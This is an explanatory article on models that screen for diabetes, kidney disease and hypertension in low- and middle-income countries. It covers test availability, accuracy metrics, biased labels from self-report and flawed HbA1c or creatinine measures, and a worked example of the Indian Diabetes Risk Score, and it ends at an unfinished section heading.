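# AI diagnosis of chronic disease in low- and middle-income countries: scarce data, questionnaire-based inputs and the limits of deployment

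## Chronic disease where laboratory tests are scarce

AI diagnosis of chronic disease in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs, as classified by the World Bank) uses models to estimate who has a long-lasting illness, such as diabetes or kidney disease, from information that a clinic can collect without a laboratory. The models take in answers to questions about age, family history or smoking, and simple measurements such as weight, waist size and blood pressure. Some are short formulas that a nurse can calculate on paper, and others are machine-learning models trained on patient records. More recently, researchers have also given the same information to large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and answer written prompts.

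Interest in these models comes from a shortage of laboratory tests. Millions of people in LMICs have a chronic disease without knowing it, and the clinics nearest to them often lack the test needed to diagnose it.

### How clinicians establish each disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines diabetes by blood sugar: a fasting plasma glucose of 7.0 mmol/L (126 mg/dL) or more, a glucose of 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) or more at any time of day, or an HbA1c of 6.5% or more. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. A glucometer, a handheld device, measures glucose in seconds from a finger-prick drop of blood on a disposable strip, but HbA1c usually needs a laboratory or a more expensive analyser. Some people meet the threshold on one test but not the other, and a person without symptoms normally needs a second abnormal result before a clinician diagnoses diabetes.

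Chronic kidney disease (CKD) is a lasting loss of kidney function or a lasting sign of kidney damage. A laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and a formula combines the result with age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter. A patient has CKD if, for more than three months, this rate stays below 60 millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size, or the urine contains albumin, a blood protein. A paper strip can detect albumin at the bedside, but measuring creatinine generally requires an analyser, and the three-month rule means that diagnosis takes more than one visit.

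Clinicians can diagnose high blood pressure with only a cuff, usually from readings of 140/90 mmHg or more on two separate days. Cardiovascular risk is the chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Clinicians estimate it with a chart that uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and, in most versions, diabetes and total cholesterol. Measuring cholesterol requires a blood test, and some charts use body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) instead.

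High blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease often cause no symptoms at first, so clinics that wait for patients to report symptoms diagnose these diseases late. Raised blood pressure usually causes no sensation. Diabetes causes thirst and frequent urination only when glucose is well above the diagnostic threshold and sugar spills into the urine. Many people therefore learn that they have diabetes only once they already have complications, according to the International Diabetes Federation's *Over 250 million people worldwide unaware they have diabetes*. Kidneys have enough spare capacity that a person can lose more than half of their kidney function without noticing.

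### The size of the undiagnosed population

National surveys that test the blood of a random sample of adults can count people whose disease clinics have missed. *Diabetes Prevalence and Its Relationship With Education, Wealth, and BMI* (Seiglie, Marcus and colleagues, 2020) pooled 29 such surveys from LMICs, conducted between 2008 and 2016 with 588,574 participants aged 25 or older. It classed people as undiagnosed if their blood value crossed the WHO threshold for diabetes and they reported no earlier diagnosis. Overall, 7.5% of adults had diabetes and 4.9% had undiagnosed diabetes, about two-thirds of all cases. The undiagnosed share was 62% in the sub-Saharan African surveys and 24% in those from the Middle East and Central Asia. More than half of the people with undiagnosed diabetes had a BMI below 25 (normal or underweight), so testing only overweight patients would miss most of them.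 These counts are probably a little high, because the surveys did not repeat the blood test to confirm the diagnosis, as a clinic would want to.

The newest worldwide figures are from Teufel, Orgutsova and colleagues (2026), in *Global, Regional, and National Estimates of Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults*. They estimated that 42.8% of adults with diabetes, or 251.7 million people, were undiagnosed in 2024. The share was 58.7% in low-income countries and 28.9% in high-income ones, and ranged from 16.2% in Colombia to 90.4% in Burkina Faso. Most undiagnosed adults (206.0 million) lived in middle-income countries, including 127.1 million in China, India and Indonesia. Fewer than one country in twenty had reached WHO's target of diagnosing 80% of cases. Teufel and colleagues had data from 109 of 215 countries and territories and estimated the rest from countries of similar region and income, so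 their uncertainty range of 250.4 to 253.0 million looks too narrow.

According to another worldwide analysis, reported by Patient Care Online (2025), the share of people with diabetes who are diagnosed rose by only 8.3 percentage points between 2000 and 2023, and fewer than 20% of those in central sub-Saharan Africa know they have it. Estimates of the total number of people with diabetes differ much more. The International Diabetes Federation counts 589 million adults, while Zhou, Rayner and colleagues (2024), in *Worldwide trends in diabetes prevalence and treatment from 1990 to 2022*, estimated 828 million, at least partly because they counted anyone who crossed either the glucose or the HbA1c threshold. They also estimated that 445 million people aged 30 or older with diabetes took no medicine for it. This is more than the number undiagnosed because it includes people who know they have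 diabetes but are not treated.

### Which tests a primary care clinic has

In the 2021 survey behind WHO's *Assessing national capacity for the prevention and control of noncommunicable diseases*, health ministries reported which basic tests were "generally available", meaning present in at least half of public primary care facilities. Blood pressure measurement met that standard in 93% of countries, blood glucose in 90%, urine albumin strips in 67% and total cholesterol in 66%. WHO considers these four tests essential, along with height and weight measurement. All six were generally available in 89% of high-income countries and 26% of low-income ones.

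Surveyors who visit facilities find fewer tests available. Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries*, analysed surveys of 8,512 facilities from 2004 to 2018. They counted a test as available only if staff said the site performed it and the surveyor saw the equipment in working order, or if records showed that the site sent samples elsewhere. Median availability of the tests expected at each level of care was 19.1% in basic primary care, where there is no doctor or nurse, 49.2% in more advanced primary care and 68.4% in hospitals. Strips and other tests that need no instrument were the most common, helped by years of international funding for HIV and malaria. Sending samples away did little to fill the gap, with a median of 1.6% for basic blood chemistry, which normally includes creatinine.

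*The Lancet Commission on diagnostics* (Fleming, Horton and colleagues) also estimates that, excluding HIV and malaria, about 19% of people in low- and lower-middle-income countries have access to the simplest tests in primary care. The two studies share four authors and probably much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

Some of those surveys are nearly two decades old. Two later sets of inspections give separate figures for the relevant items. *An analysis of health facility services readiness for non-communicable diseases* (Singh, Kaul and Rawandale, 2024) covers surveys of 7,606 facilities of all levels in eight LMICs, from 2015 to 2021. *Primary healthcare system readiness for the prevention and management of non-communicable diseases* (Nakarmi, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2026) reports on visits to 105 primary care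 facilities in Nepal between 2020 and 2022.

| Item | Countries where it is generally available (WHO, 2021) | Facilities in eight LMICs (Singh and colleagues) | Primary care facilities in Nepal (Nakarmi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing scales | 91% (with height) | 90% | 90% |
| Blood-pressure cuff | 93% | 87% | 96% |
| Blood glucose test | 90% | 69% | 43% have a glucometer, 29% have strips |
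| Urine protein or albumin strip | 67% | 28% | – |
| Kidney function blood test | – | 19% | – |

The gap between columns is widest for glucose, partly because the ministries count a country as passing once half of its facilities have the test. Glucometers also need strips, which were harder to find in Nepal than the devices themselves. Singh and colleagues' figures are probably also too high, because they left out facilities with no recorded answer. If all of these facilities lacked the test, glucose testing would fall to 48% of facilities and kidney function testing to 6%. Nepal's sample came only from districts where the government had already introduced its chronic disease programme.

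Local surveys give more detail on tests that the large surveys cover only briefly. In Osun State, Nigeria, *Preparedness of primary health care facilities* found a glucometer in 11 of 33 rural facilities and 15 of 33 urban ones, and a creatinine test in none of the rural facilities and two of the urban ones. In the Puno region of Peru, *Healthcare facility readiness and availability for hypertension and type 2 diabetes care* reports that 80% of facilities could test fasting glucose but only 27% could test HbA1c, and that many technicians and nurses did not know everything their test strips could measure. Tape measures are far more common. *Service availability and readiness for diabetes and hypertension care among health facilities* found one in 16 of 19 primary facilities in Lagos.

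The case for replacing a test with a model differs by disease. High blood pressure needs almost no substitute test, because staff measure it with a cuff and most clinics own one, although MLO's *Many patients don’t manage their hypertension, WHO says* (2025) lists a shortage of devices among the obstacles to treating the nearly 1.4 billion people affected. Diabetes can be tested with a cheap strip, so a model is worth using only if it helps staff decide whom to test. A working substitute would add most for chronic kidney disease, but the shortage of tests also makes that model the hardest to train, because a clinic that never measures creatinine has no records from which a model could learn who has the disease.

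Patients may not get a test even where it is available. *Diabetes risk and provision of diabetes prevention activities* (Rahim, Flood and colleagues, 2023) examined adults in 44 LMICs who were at high risk of diabetes because of their weight or a borderline blood value. Only 37.1% reported ever having had a glucose test.

### Four tasks that papers run together

Papers in this field use "diagnosis", "detection" and "prediction" almost interchangeably. When a 52-year-old woman who has never had a blood test visits a health post, one could ask whether she should have a glucose test today, whether she has diabetes now, whether she will develop it in the next ten years, or what the nurse should do about the complaint that brought her in. Each question needs a different kind of model and evidence.

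Screening identifies which people without a known diagnosis should have a confirmatory test. A screening tool can raise many false alarms and still be useful, provided that the confirmatory test is available and people take it.

Diagnosis establishes that a patient has a disease, using an agreed test or criterion. The reference standard is the test whose result researchers treat as the truth. A model that makes the diagnosis has no later test to catch its mistakes, so it needs to be far more accurate than a screening tool, and a questionnaire could seldom be that accurate.

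To check a prediction of future disease, researchers have to spend years following people who do not yet have it to see who develops it. In the surveys above, Rahim and colleagues excluded everyone with diabetes and then assessed who was at risk of it, whereas Seiglie and colleagues counted people who had it on the day of the survey. A model trained on the second kind of data, with questions and blood sample taken on the same day, estimates present disease, even if the paper's title refers to prediction.

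Decision support software advises a health worker, who makes the decision. The patient usually already has a complaint or a known illness, and the software suggests possible causes, a next test or a treatment. Researchers have to judge the advice by what the health worker then did and how the patient fared, because no single blood value can show whether it was good.

### How researchers measure accuracy

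Suppose a community health worker, a local lay worker with short training, gives a questionnaire to 1,000 adults who have never been diagnosed with diabetes, and 50 of them have it. That is close to the rate Seiglie and colleagues found. The questionnaire flags 40 of the 50, and 285 of the 950 who do not have it.

A tool that screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have diabetes, might flag 40 of those 50 and 285 of the other 950. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, is 70%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 12% (40 of 325). Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a hospital clinic where half of the patients had diabetes, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value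 of 73%.

Accuracy, the share of people a tool classifies correctly, is misleading when a disease is uncommon. In the example, a tool that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate, because 950 of the 1,000 people do not have the disease, but it would miss everyone who does. Many papers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for the tool that flags nobody and 75% for the questionnaire.

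Unlike these figures, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off, a score above which the tool flags a person. It is the chance that a tool ranks a random ill person above a random person without the disease, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two ill people score 9 and 5, and three people without the disease score 7, 4 and 2. The ill person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the AUC.

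Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of disease. If a model gives 100 people a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should turn out to have the disease. If only 8 do, the model overstates the risk, even if it ranks people well from lowest to highest risk.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for people with the disease and 0 for people without it. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a person with the disease and 0.3 to a person without it, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065.

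A Brier score is hard to interpret without the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. A model that gives everyone the prevalence p as their probability has a squared error of (1 − p)² for the share p who are ill and p² for the rest, so its Brier score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is 0.0475 at a prevalence of 5% and 0.25 at 50%. A Brier score of 0.05 is therefore very good when half of the people are ill, but worse than this constant prediction when 5% are. The constant prediction is also perfectly calibrated, because a share p of the people given the probability p have the disease, but its AUC is only 0.5 because it ranks everyone equally.

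## What counts as a true case

Each patient record carries a label marking the patient as ill or not ill. During training, software adjusts the model so that its predictions match these labels as closely as possible, and researchers then usually test the model against labels of the same kind. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model learns the error, and the test cannot reveal it because its labels are wrong in the same way.

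### Where labels come from

Most labels for chronic disease come from a blood test or other measurement taken in a survey, a diagnosis in a medical record, or a person's report that a doctor has told them they have the disease.

Surveys can find people whom clinics have missed, because researchers test everyone in the sample. But researchers usually take only one measurement, and a clinic would want a repeat test. A blood test can also miss people whose treatment works, so survey researchers normally count anyone who takes medicine for the disease as a case. *Hypertension and diabetes prevalence, associated factors, care cascade, and quality of life* used reported diagnoses, medicine use and a glucose reading to identify diabetes among 5,296 adults aged 40 or older in The Gambia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Of the 735 people it counted as having diabetes, 49.7% had no earlier diagnosis, so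 about half of the cases depended on a single glucose reading.

A diagnosis in a medical record is often based on repeated tests, so most people with one probably have the disease. People without a recorded diagnosis are harder to classify, because they may have tested negative or never been tested, and researchers cannot tell which unless the record also contains test results.

Self-report misses people who have not been diagnosed, and those who did not understand their diagnosis, have forgotten it or do not want to mention it. In a cohort from two Argentine cities, described in *Increased Prevalence of Diabetes in Argentina*, self-report had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 99% against direct measurement. Specificity is not always so high. In a Kurdish population in Iran, *Socio-demographic correlates of diabetes self-reporting validity* found that 213 of the 523 people who reported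 diabetes neither took medicine for it nor had a high fasting glucose. Some may have controlled their blood sugar through diet, and others may have mistaken a warning about a borderline result for a diagnosis.

### How a model learns access to care

Suppose that 10% of both rich and poor people have diabetes, but clinics have diagnosed 70% of cases among the rich and only 30% among the poor. In a survey of 1,000 people from each group, 70 rich and 30 poor people would report the disease. A model trained on these reports would estimate a risk of 7% for the rich and 3% for the poor, and the whole difference would come from access to care.

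The usual checks would not catch this. The model is perfectly calibrated against the self-reports, because 7% of rich people and 3% of poor people report having diabetes. Its AUC is 0.61 against the self-reports but would be 0.5 against the true disease.

The model does even worse at screening. Of the 930 rich people who report no diabetes, 30 have it (3.2%), compared with 70 of the 970 poor people (7.2%). A clinic that used the model to decide whom to test first would start with the rich, although a test is less than half as likely to find a case among them. Among people who report no diabetes, the model's AUC is 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

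Real surveys show a milder version of this pattern. Nichols, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of using self-report versus objective measures of cardiometabolic conditions*, compared the reports of 55,392 older adults in India with measurements of their blood pressure and HbA1c. They also counted anyone who took medicine for hypertension or diabetes as a case. Only 57.0% of people with diabetes reported it. The share was 49.5% among people with no schooling and 65.1% in the most educated group, and it was 50.5% in rural areas and 63.7% in cities.

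Diabetes was more common among educated people in this sample, but self-report exaggerated the difference. The most educated group had 2.1 times the prevalence of people with no schooling by blood test and medicine use, and 2.6 times by self-report. The true sensitivity of self-report is probably lower than 57%. The interviewers asked about medicine only if a person had already reported a diagnosis, so everyone the researchers counted as a case because of medicine use had also self-reported diabetes.

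Self-report can also distort how much a model relies on other inputs. Nichols and colleagues found that 59.3% of overweight or obese people with high blood pressure reported it, compared with 44.1% of those of normal weight. A model trained on these reports would overstate the effect of weight on blood pressure. The gap for diabetes was much smaller (59.1% compared with 55.3%).

Vellakkal, Millett and colleagues (2014), in *Are estimates of socioeconomic inequalities in chronic disease artefactually narrowed*, found a similar bias in WHO surveys of 42,464 adults in six countries. They used a concentration index, which runs from −1 if only the poorest people have a disease to +1 if only the richest do. For high blood pressure, the index by wealth was 0.29 in Ghana and 0.19 in India based on reported diagnoses, but 0.03 in both countries based on blood pressure readings. In the other four countries,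 it fell to slightly below zero. The surveys had too little data to make the same comparison for diabetes.

Access to care also changes over time. *Increased Prevalence of Diabetes in Argentina* attributes the rise in self-reported diabetes between two national surveys to easier access to health care, not to more disease. A model trained on the earlier survey would predict risks that were too low for the later one, even if nobody's health had changed. The same concerns apply to any model with self-reported labels, including a diabetes model trained on survey data from Ghana.

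### When only some people have the reference test

Partial verification means that only some of the people in a study, usually those who are positive on a first test, get the reference test. Researchers often do this to save money, since most people who are negative on the first test do not have the disease. As a result, they do not find the cases that the first test missed.

In the earlier screening example, the questionnaire flagged 325 of 1,000 adults, including 40 of the 50 with diabetes. Of the 675 people it did not flag, 10 have diabetes. The accuracy researchers calculate depends on how many of these 675 people have a blood test.

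| Who has the blood test | Cases found among flagged people | Cases found among the rest | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 40 | 10 | 80% | 70% |
| All flagged people and a random fifth of the rest | 40 | 2 | 95% | 32% |
| Only flagged people, with everyone else counted as healthy | 40 | 0 | 100% | 70% |

In the second row, researchers test 135 of the people without a flag and find 2 cases, so the apparent sensitivity is 40 out of 42. Specificity looks far too low because the calculation leaves out most of the healthy people without a flag, who were not tested. Researchers can correct both figures if they chose the 135 people at random. Each represents five people, so the 2 cases become 10 and the 133 healthy people become 665, which gives the true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 70%. In the third row, researchers cannot correct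 the figures because nobody without a flag had a blood test. Positive predictive value is 12% in all three rows because it depends only on the flagged people, all of whom had the test.

Hospital records often have the same problem, though no one planned it. Doctors tend to order glucose tests for patients who are overweight or have a family history of diabetes. If researchers count untested patients as healthy, a model that uses weight and family history will seem to find nearly every case, because doctors looked for cases mainly among people with those risk factors.

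In the mountains of northern India, for example, Anderson, Grills and colleagues (2019) measured HbA1c in 499 adults for *Prevalence of diabetes and pre-diabetes in rural Tehri Garhwal, India*. They planned a later glucose test only for people with a result of 5.7% or more, the lower limit for prediabetes. They analysed 140 of these people, who had the glucose test about 100 days after the first test, and it showed diabetes in 18. If one treats glucose as the truth, an HbA1c cut-off of 5.7% has a sensitivity of 100% in this group, but only because the analysis left out everyone below the cut-off.

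Anderson and colleagues concluded that the two tests performed similarly for diabetes, since HbA1c identified 16 cases in this group and glucose identified 18. But only 10 people were positive on both. Two tests can therefore produce similar totals while differing greatly in which people they identify as ill, and this matters because a model learns from each person's diagnosis.

### Fasting glucose and HbA1c find different people

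Larger studies show the same disagreement. Researchers pooled 117 population studies from 45 countries, in which 364,825 adults had both fasting glucose and HbA1c tests. The share of people with diabetes who were previously undiagnosed ranged from 30% in high-income Western countries to 66% in South Asia.

All of these newly detected people had crossed the diabetes threshold on at least one test, but the tests often gave different results. Worldwide, 34% had crossed both thresholds, 29% only the fasting glucose threshold and 37% only the HbA1c threshold. In every region, between 29% and 39% had crossed both.

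This disagreement limits how accurate a model can appear. Of every 100 newly detected people, 63 have a high fasting glucose and 71 have a high HbA1c. A model that predicted fasting glucose status perfectly would flag only 34 of the 71 people with a high HbA1c, so its sensitivity among undiagnosed people would be 48% if researchers tested it against HbA1c labels.

The direction of the disagreement also varies by region. In sub-Saharan Africa, 54% of newly detected people had high HbA1c but normal fasting glucose, whereas in central and eastern Europe 55% had the opposite pattern. A survey in sub-Saharan Africa that measured only fasting glucose would therefore classify more than half of these people as healthy. The African figure is less certain than the European one because it comes from only seven studies, two of them in Mauritius, which is richer than most of the region.

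The same researchers built equations to predict a high HbA1c from fasting glucose, age, sex, BMI and region in people without a diagnosis, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. These equations used measured glucose. If a study reports a higher AUC for a model without any blood test, against HbA1c labels in undiagnosed people, readers should look for an error in the study before believing the result.

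Researchers can reduce false positives by counting only people who cross both thresholds, since they are the most likely to be clinically diagnosed later and to develop complications. This excludes about two-thirds of the people who cross at least one. It would probably also change what a model learns about BMI, because people with a higher BMI were more likely to cross both thresholds and less likely to have a high fasting glucose alone.

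### Conditions that distort HbA1c

HbA1c is haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, with glucose attached. Glucose builds up on haemoglobin during a red blood cell's life of about 120 days. If the cells die early, HbA1c is too low for the person's blood sugar, and if they live longer than usual, it is too high.

G6PD deficiency, an inherited shortage of an enzyme that protects red blood cells, shortens the cells' lifespan. It is common in regions with malaria because it gives some protection against severe malaria. Bentley, Ntabadde and colleagues (2026), in *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, studied adults born in sub-Saharan Africa who lived around Washington, DC. Average HbA1c was 4.6% in the 54 people with the deficiency and 5.5% in those without it, although their glucose levels were similar. *Insights into the genetic aetiology of diabetes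 in Africa* reports a similar difference for a common African variant of the gene, of 0.81 percentage points in men and 0.68 in women who have no normal copy. A man whose HbA1c would otherwise be 7.0% would, with a reduction of 0.9 points, have a result of 6.1%, which is below the 6.5% threshold for diabetes.

Bentley and colleagues also gave participants a sugary drink and measured their glucose two hours later. Seventeen people with the deficiency had diabetes or prediabetes by fasting or two-hour glucose, and HbA1c identified none of them, even at the lower cut-off of 5.7%. Among people with normal enzyme activity, it identified only 98 of the 195 cases.

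This low sensitivity is compatible with the pooled finding that HbA1c identifies more new cases than fasting glucose in sub-Saharan Africa, because the two comparisons use different standards. In Bentley and colleagues' study, most abnormal results came from the two-hour test, and only about a third of the people with an abnormal result had high fasting glucose. HbA1c can therefore miss many people whom the two-hour test would find and still identify people whom a fasting test would miss.

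G6PD deficiency also affects diagnoses in medical records. In *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent*, Martin, Samuel and colleagues (2025) estimated from British health data that about one in seven Black men and one in 63 Asian men carry a variant that causes it. Fewer than one in 50 carriers had been diagnosed with the deficiency, so researchers could not use these records to identify people whose HbA1c was misleading. Men with a variant received their diabetes diagnosis 4.1 years later on average, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.7 years) because it comes from only about 30 carriers with diabetes.

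The error carries over into any risk score that uses HbA1c as an input. Martin and colleagues used a score that British doctors rely on to calculate the ten-year diabetes risk of two imaginary men with identical risk factors. Without HbA1c in the score, both men had a risk of 48.6%. When the average HbA1c of men who later developed diabetes was added, the risk was 71% for the man without the variant and 30% for the man with it.

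Iron deficiency raises HbA1c, probably because red blood cells live longer. Souza and Domingueti (2026), in *Interference of iron deficiency in glycated hemoglobin testing and its clinical implications*, pooled 30 studies and found that HbA1c was 0.66 percentage points higher in people with iron deficiency anaemia. In 14 studies of iron treatment, it fell by 0.50 points. Results differed widely between studies, partly because laboratories used different methods. An increase of 0.66 points would move a person from 6.0% to above the diabetes threshold, so where iron deficiency is common, HbA1c labels may include many false cases, particularly among women.

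Not all evidence from anaemic populations fits this pattern. Two-thirds of the people Anderson and colleagues retested had moderate or severe anaemia. HbA1c classed more people as prediabetic than glucose did, but the margin was the same in those with and without that degree of anaemia. The study measured haemoglobin but not iron, so the anaemic group may have included people whose anaemia was not caused by iron deficiency.

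Sickle cell trait (carrying one copy of the sickle cell gene) may matter less. *Impact of haemoglobin variants on the diagnostic sensitivity of glycated haemoglobin* (Balungi, Niwaha and colleagues, 2024) compared four laboratory methods for HbA1c with two weeks of continuous glucose readings in 182 Ugandans with type 2 diabetes. All four methods followed average glucose closely, and equally well in people with and without the trait. The participants already had diabetes, and most had high blood sugar, so the study gives little information on people near the diagnostic threshold. Balungi and colleagues cite a Tanzanian study in which HbA1c was too low in people who had both the trait and blood sugar in the prediabetic range. Individual laboratories can also disagree. *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait* reports one patient whose results from two methods clearly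 differed.

### Estimated and measured kidney function

Labels for chronic kidney disease usually depend on a formula that estimates kidney function from creatinine. Creatinine comes mainly from muscle, so a person with little muscle can have a normal level even if their kidneys filter poorly. The most widely used formulas come from research in high-income countries.

*Measurement of kidney function in Malawi, South Africa, and Uganda* (Fabian, Kalyesubula and colleagues, 2022) compared the formulas with a direct measurement in 2,578 adults. The researchers injected iohexol, which the kidneys remove from the blood, and took blood samples over four hours to see how fast it disappeared. Median kidney function was 81 millilitres per minute by this measurement, but 99 by a widely recommended 2021 creatinine formula. The table compares that formula with a European creatinine formula and one that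 uses cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does.

| Method | People with kidney function below 60 | Estimates within 30% of the measured value, all participants | Estimates within 30% of the measured value, participants with measured function below 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iohexol measurement | 19% | – | – |
| Creatinine formula (2021) | 5% | 60% | 14% |
| European creatinine formula | 8% | 71% | 20% |
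| Cystatin C formula | 21% | 70% | 34% |

The creatinine formulas were least accurate for the people with the worst kidney function, whom a screening programme most needs to find. Labels from the 2021 formula would undercount people with low kidney function by nearly three-quarters. A model trained on those labels might also wrongly associate thinness with healthy kidneys, because many thin people have little muscle and therefore low creatinine.

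Fabian and colleagues selected participants partly by their estimated kidney function, so 19% is not the prevalence in the general population. They also used their measurements to estimate prevalence in population samples from six African countries, and low kidney function was still more than twice as common as when estimated with the creatinine formulas. They measured each person only once, so they could not confirm that low function had lasted for the required three months.

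Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the iohexol measurement, which is difficult to do in rural areas. When Fabian and colleagues kept only the highest-quality measurements, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from 65% to 71% for a 2009 creatinine formula. This selection also removed most people with very low kidney function, so it probably made the formulas look better than they are.

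Fabian and colleagues used their own African data to build a new formula for estimating kidney function, but age, sex and creatinine explained only 20–25% of the variation in measured kidney function, and adding BMI made almost no difference. In a separate group of patients, the new formula identified 39% of those with kidney function below 60, compared with 67% for an existing formula. A machine-learning model with the same inputs would have the same limit, because people with the same age, sex and creatinine can have very different kidney function.

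Most smaller studies found that the formulas do badly when kidney function is low. *Estimating Kidney Function in HIV-Infected Adults in Kenya* found that 80–92% of estimates were within 30% of the measured value in people with kidney function of 90 millilitres per minute or more, but that accuracy was poor in the few people below 90. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* found that the 2021 formula overestimated kidney function by an average of 19 millilitres per minute among 412 adults in India, and that only 41% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value.

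Some older formulas also raised the result for Black patients, because African Americans in the original studies had higher kidney function at the same creatinine level. This adjustment does not suit African populations. *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults* reports that 93 healthy adults in Kinshasa had a mean measured function of 92.0, while the estimates averaged 105.5 with the adjustment and 87.2 without it. Researchers who use old records therefore need to know which formula the laboratory used, or recalculate the estimates from the creatinine values.

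Cystatin C would give better labels for groups of people, but its estimates for individuals are still often wrong. In Uganda it is also more expensive and harder to obtain than creatinine, according to *Comparison of the prevalence and associated factors of chronic kidney disease*, so most new datasets there will probably keep using creatinine.

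## How questions and body measurements stand in for a blood test

A questionnaire collects facts that are more common among people with diabetes than among other people. A model uses these facts, rather than a measurement of blood glucose, to raise or lower its estimate of the chance that someone has the disease.

Some of the facts gathered from questions and body measurements are causes of diabetes. Fat around the abdomen makes the body respond less to insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Inactive muscles take up less glucose, and the pancreas tends to release less insulin as people age. Other facts only accompany the disease. High blood pressure, for example, often occurs in people with diabetes because the two conditions share causes such as excess weight. A family history reflects both shared genes and shared habits. A model can use either kind of fact equally well,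 provided that it is more common among people with diabetes.

### From a regression to a points score

The Indian Diabetes Risk Score (IDRS) uses a person's age, waist size, physical activity and whether their parents have diabetes. Mohan, Deepa and colleagues (2005), in *A Simplified Indian Diabetes Risk Score for Screening for Undiagnosed Diabetic Subjects*, derived it from a survey in Chennai. They excluded 143 people who already knew they had diabetes, gave the other 2,207 a sugary drink, measured their glucose two hours later and found diabetes in 10.1% of them.

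They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates how much each fact changes the odds of disease. The odds are the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it, so a 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. If p is the probability of disease, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if a statement about the person, such as "aged 50 or over", is true and 0 if it is false. Software chooses the coefficients (the b values) that fit the data best. A true statement with coefficient b multiplies the odds by e^b, where e is about 2.718. The table lists Mohan and colleagues' published coefficients, the resulting change in odds and the points in the final score.

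| Input | Answer | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 35–49 | 0.84 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Age | 50 or over | 1.47 | 4.3 | 30 |
| Waist | 80–89 cm (women), 90–99 cm (men) | 0.44 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Waist | 90 cm or more (women), 100 cm or more (men) | 0.81 | 2.2 | 20 |
| Activity | Regular exercise or strenuous work | 1.13 | 3.1 | 20 |
| Activity | Neither | 1.45 | 4.3 | 30 |
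| Parents with diabetes | One | 0.54 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Parents with diabetes | Both | 0.83 | 2.3 | 20 |

Being under 35, having a smaller waist, combining regular exercise with strenuous work, and having no parent with diabetes each score 0. Multiplying a coefficient by ten, rounding to the nearest 5 and doubling the result gives every points value in the table. For age 50 or over, the coefficient of 1.47 becomes 14.7, then 15, then 30 points. The highest possible total is 100.

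Suppose the 52-year-old woman at the health post keeps a shop, takes no exercise, has a waist of 84 cm and has no parent with diabetes. She scores 70, with 30 points for age, 10 for waist and 30 for activity. Mohan and colleagues recommend a blood test at 60 or more, so the nurse should offer her one. A farmer of the same age and waist size, who does heavy work and whose mother has diabetes, also scores 70 (30 + 10 + 20 + 10). The unrounded regression coefficients add up to 3.36 for the shopkeeper and 3.58 for the farmer, which makes the farmer's odds of diabetes about 25% higher. Rounding the coefficients to points removes this difference, but it lets a nurse add up the score in her head.

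About 18% of the people in Chennai who scored exactly 70 had diabetes, as calculated from the published results, so a total of 70 does not mean that either woman probably has it.

At the cut-off of 60, the score had a sensitivity of 72.5%, a specificity of 60.1% and an AUC of 0.698. People with diabetes were 1.8 times as likely as other people to score 60 or more (72.5% compared with 39.9%), so a score in that range multiplies the odds of diabetes by 1.8. If a person's chance of diabetes was 10% before scoring, a score of 60 or more raises it to 17% and a lower score reduces it to 5%.

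A blood test shifts the probability much further. An Indian guideline, Bajaj (2018), *RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, cites the same Chennai study on HbA1c. In that study, an HbA1c of 6.1% or more had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 87.9% against two-hour glucose. By the same calculation, a positive HbA1c result would raise the chance of diabetes from 10% to 45%, and a negative one would lower it to 1.5%.

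The Chennai figures for IDRS are probably a little too good, because Mohan and colleagues tested the score on the people they had used to build it. They gave physical activity up to 30 of the score's 100 points, although it had no statistically significant association with diabetes once the regression accounted for the other inputs. They argued that age might have masked its effect.

Mohan and colleagues designed IDRS to save money. By their estimate, giving 100,000 adults a glucose test would cost 3 million rupees and find 10,100 cases. Using the score first and testing only people who score 60 or more would cost 1.44 million rupees and find 7,272. The cost of each case found would fall from about 297 to 198 rupees, but more than 2,800 people with diabetes would not be tested.

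### What other questionnaires ask

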